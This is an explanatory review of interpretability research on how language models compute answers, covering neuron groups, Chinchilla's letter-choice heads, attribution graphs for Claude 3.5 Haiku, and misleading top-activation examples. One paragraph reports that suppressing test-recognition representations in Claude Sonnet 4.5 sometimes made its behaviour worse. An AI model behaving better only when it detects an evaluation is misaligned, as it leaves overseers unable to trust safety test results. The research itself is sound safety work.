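In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups without choosing the tasks first. They recorded which neurons most influenced each of ten million predictions by Llama 3.1 8B, and grouped neurons that occurred together unusually often. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely unchanged.

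In one group, six neurons in six layers make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing three could change it considerably. Because of this redundancy, different searches may select different neurons. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from the prompt, removing a single neuron disrupted the predictions.

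Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most groups had simple functions, such as completing a common phrase or making a particular word less likely. The method covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a mechanism that reads the numbers in a sum at earlier positions and adds them at the end.

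## Circuit claims about large language models

The circuits described above come from models with at most about eight billion parameters. Researchers have tried to explain larger models in different ways. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks a letter in multiple-choice questions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published partly automated diagrams of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, reaches individual answers. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that most neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one recognisable function, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

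The headline percentages from these studies measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Study | Model | Share reported | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 80% | Positive direct effects on the right letter, supplied by 45 components |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | About 25% | Prompts for which the diagrams gave satisfying insight |
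| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion parameters | About 90% | Neuron "poles" with one main job |

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The Chinchilla prompts contain a question, four options labelled A to D, and an unfinished line that the model completes with the answer's letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then find its label. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, on six subjects in which Chinchilla does well. That step is hard for smaller models. A version with seven billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, which is close to guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The largest model scored 68% by letter.

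Chinchilla rescales the residual stream, the sum of its components' outputs, before computing the logits. Treating the scale as fixed makes each logit a sum of contributions from individual components, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit above the average for the four letters. Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the positive contributions.

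This percentage leaves out components that lower the right letter's score. If the positive contributions add up to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the net effect is 6. Components with 80% of the positive total would then contribute 8, which is more than the net effect. A better test copies the activations of all 45 components from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer, so the components carry the choice of letter.

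However, they are only part of the circuit. The test finds a cross-section through which the answer passes to the output, and the components in it depend on earlier ones. The effects of single components were also hard to interpret. The two with the largest direct effects mattered much less when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Later components may have compensated for the change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do.

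The researchers sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the last token:

- **Correct-letter heads** attend to the right label and copy it to the output.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single-letter heads** attend mostly to one fixed letter.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Most single-letter heads can't solve the task alone, because they behave much the same whichever answer is right. Many of the MLP blocks also favour one or two letters. Good performance on the benchmark may therefore come from a general procedure combined with parts that work only for particular letters.

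The correct-letter heads looked most like a general procedure. Information in Chinchilla flows only forward through the text, and each label comes before the text of its option, so the label B cannot contain information about whether option B is right. In the proposed explanation, other heads first move information from the text of the right option to the last token, and the correct-letter heads then use it to find the matching label. Patching the most prominent of these earlier heads, in layer 24, had a large effect, mainly because the correct-letter heads depend on it. Lieberum and colleagues did not test every connection in this account.

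### What happened when the labels changed

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Lieberum and colleagues asked what the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads represent. One possibility was that they represented a general feature such as "second item in a list", which would work whatever the items were called.

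They found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance on ordinary questions. They chose these dimensions using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most. This method leaves less room for overfitting than distributed alignment search because it does not fit the directions to a proposed variable, but it can miss a direction that matters if the data vary little along it.

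The number three is less informative than it might seem, because any four points lie in a space of at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. If a head has one typical key for each of the four labels, three dimensions can separate them, whether the keys represent positions in a list or the letters themselves. Changing the prompts helps distinguish these possibilities.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
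|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between options instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The full model did poorly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The three-dimensional description only partly generalizes to random letters. The queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which weakens the match between them. The model may have learned a feature for list positions that works best with familiar labels, or it may combine position with the identity of the letter. The numbers are a weaker test of the explanation because the model could not do the task well with them.

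Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the mechanism as short pseudocode in which the keys hold item numbers. They warned that these names are only approximately right and that the code would not reliably predict what happens with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Their 2023 study showed that patching and attention analysis could be run on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but that locating important heads was much easier than explaining what they compute. The researchers called the work very labour-intensive and recommended automating it.

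### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers automated much of the work of finding circuits. *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced one another and the output.

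In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might simply associate Dallas with Austin. The researchers investigate this in several steps:

1. **Train a replacement.** A cross-layer transcoder learns to imitate the model's MLP blocks using sparse features, which resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives the replacement model.
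2. **Correct it for the prompt.** The transcoder's outputs differ somewhat from those of the real MLP blocks. The researchers add each difference back as an error term and keep the attention patterns that the real model used.
3. **Draw the graph.** With the attention patterns and the scale of the activations fixed, features influence one another in a linear way, so the effect of one on the next can be calculated directly. The graph also includes the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.
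4. **Prune it.** An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. **Label and test it.** People group related features and name them. They then change those features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas graph, features related to Dallas activate features related to Texas. Other features respond to the word "capital" and promote the name of a capital city. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

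To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place. The model answered "Sacramento" when they activated California features and "Atlanta" when they activated Georgia features. This is good evidence that the Texas features represent the place whose capital the model will name, because an association between Dallas and Austin alone would not predict those answers. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen compared such tests to biology experiments in which researchers switch off part of an organism to see whether it stops doing what they think that part causes.

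The interventions do not test every connection in the graph, and the strength of each intervention is a free parameter. Some replacements had to be stronger than others before the answer changed. A very strong intervention might also produce an answer through a route the model does not normally use, like the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues found.

### Error terms and coverage

With error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on the prompt under study. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up whatever the features miss. If an MLP block's output along some direction is 3.0 and the features supply 2.4 of it, the error term is 0.6. The total would still be correct if the features supplied nothing, since the error term would then be 3.0. A graph is therefore useful only if most of the influence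 passes through features that people can interpret, rather than through error terms.

The transcoder alone is much less accurate. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched that model's next-token prediction about half the time. The Haiku researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They presented the published cases as successes and said that even these capture only part of what the model does. The reported fraction depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight, so it is not comparable to a faithfulness score or an intervention success rate.

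Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows only what information a head moved, not why the head attended to the place it came from. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions, where a graph can show that the answer "B" came from the label B without explaining how the model chose that label. Lieberum and colleagues had tried to explain that choice in Chinchilla, using an older and more laborious method.

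### Tests in other models

Other researchers can now produce such graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists a public set of transcoders by Hanna and Piotrowski for this purpose. Their program, Circuit Tracer, reproduces the Dallas example in Gemma 2 2B, including interventions that change the state. This shows that the method works on another model, but it is not a fully independent check because they developed the program through an Anthropic fellowship.

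Arora and colleagues provide a more independent check. They traced the same task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, but used the MLP neurons of a Llama model instead of a trained transcoder. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as finding the state, and could change the answer by altering those groups. Sparse dictionaries can produce readable features even for random networks, so finding the intermediate step without a dictionary makes it less likely that the step is an artifact of the method. The agreement supports the general account of two-step recall, but it does not show that the two models have the same circuit or that graphs of other tasks are right.

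Anthropic has also used related methods in safety tests of whole models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This helped them judge how far the test results could be trusted, and they did not need a complete circuit to do it. The finding is evidence that certain representations affect behaviour, but it does not fully explain how the model decides what to do.

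### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is in Inception v1, a Google image model from 2014. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it is neuron 4e:55, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as responding to both cats and cars.

One way to look for a hidden feature shared by the things a neuron responds to is to test the neuron on other things with that feature. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example that if a neuron that responds to cats and cars detected sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. It reports that researchers ran such experiments and found that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars.

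Cammarata now disagrees and thinks the neuron detects pointed or V-shaped forms, which cat faces share with the fronts of cars seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other examples in the press coverage include V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron.

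These examples favour the new description because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. But HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. The two descriptions are compatible if cats and cars are the most common V-shaped objects in the images. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat than to an equally pointed flame, however, the shape is only part of the explanation. Researchers could check this with images that vary the object and the shape separately.

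It is also easier to find a common feature after seeing the examples than to predict new ones. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy makes or grows. The example is meant to show that a model may group things in ways people overlook. It also shows how much freedom an analyst has in choosing a label, since a long enough search will find something that almost any short list shares. The label could be tested on held-out examples by checking whether the neuron also responds to other Italian products and ignores red sports cars from Japan.

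### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by giving the same model sentences from several sources. Within each source, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 seemed to share a meaning, but that meaning differed between sources.

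| Source of the sentences | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object |

An analyst with only the Quora questions might have called it a song neuron. To find out how common this problem is, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets totaling about 625,000 sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a unit, the strongest examples for a random direction in activation space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were strong examples or random ones.

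| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random sentences produced far fewer patterns than the sentences in the first two rows, so the patterns in those rows were usually real properties of the sentences. But random directions produced as many patterns as the model's own units, so a readable pattern does not show that a unit has a special role. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

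Much of this follows from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. The northern edge of one town may have factories and that of another may have large gardens, but "north" does not mean factories or gardens. Likewise, a dataset's strongest examples along a direction can share a topic because they are neighbours, even if the direction does not represent that topic anywhere else.

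Unusual sentences made the examples less varied. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top examples, and one question about a rap lyric was among the top ten for 56 units. However, the problem remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences. Results also varied by annotator. One found 0.56 patterns per set on average, and another found 1.6.

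The researchers also found evidence of directions with a more general meaning. They divided each dataset's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. By chance, this would happen about 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23 to 30% of word-unit pairs in single datasets, and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a pattern in all four for only about one pair in 13 million. Some directions therefore track the same words across very different texts, but an analyst who used one dataset would find many more that do not generalise.

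These units are coordinates of BERT's final output at the start-of-sentence marker, not neurons inside an MLP block. The results are therefore a warning about the method, but they do not show that MLP neurons mix concepts.

Looking only at the strongest examples can also cause the opposite error, making a neuron seem more mixed than it is. If a neuron responds to pointed shapes and the most pointed objects in a dataset are cats and cars, the top images will show two unrelated categories. The foxes and pool tables that would reveal what the categories share may appear only among the weaker activations. In a related example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a direction combines ten general concepts, and each of its top ten sentences illustrates a different one. An analyst would see no pattern even though every concept has a consistent effect. Checking several datasets and the full range of activations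 helps with both errors.

### The new neuron counts

Cammarata also applied his approach to language models. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate poles, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

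GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project had interpreted only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the increase.

The different criteria can explain some of the gap. The 1.7% figure counts neurons for which a short description written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. A neuron with one main meaning may still fail that test if its description leaves out weaker responses or doesn't predict how strongly the neuron responds. Better tools have probably also helped. The two percentages don't show by how much, but scoring the new descriptions with the old test would.

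Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and also worked on the Chinchilla study, objects to the looser criteria. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter sequence. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. A spelling pattern and a phrase about home repairs could reasonably count as two meanings, so the estimate of 90% depends on how closely related two meanings must be to count as one.

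Nanda's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the labels. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show what any pair does.

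Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as labels for objects. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he compares them to "control flow", the part of a program that determines which instructions run next, and says that a neuron often opens or closes a region of the network. Because this is a claim about what neurons cause, testing it requires changing them and measuring the effect on later layers and on the output, as Shilov and colleagues did with their groups of neurons.

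Cammarata describes his essay as a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B as preliminary. In October 2026, IBTimes UK reported that a technical companion paper was still to come. HeadTopics still described the findings as unverified and not peer-reviewed after the revision at the end of that month. To support the 90% estimate, the paper would need to define "one main job" precisely enough for others to apply, and to compare the neurons with random directions, which did as well as BERT's own units when people judged only the strongest examples.
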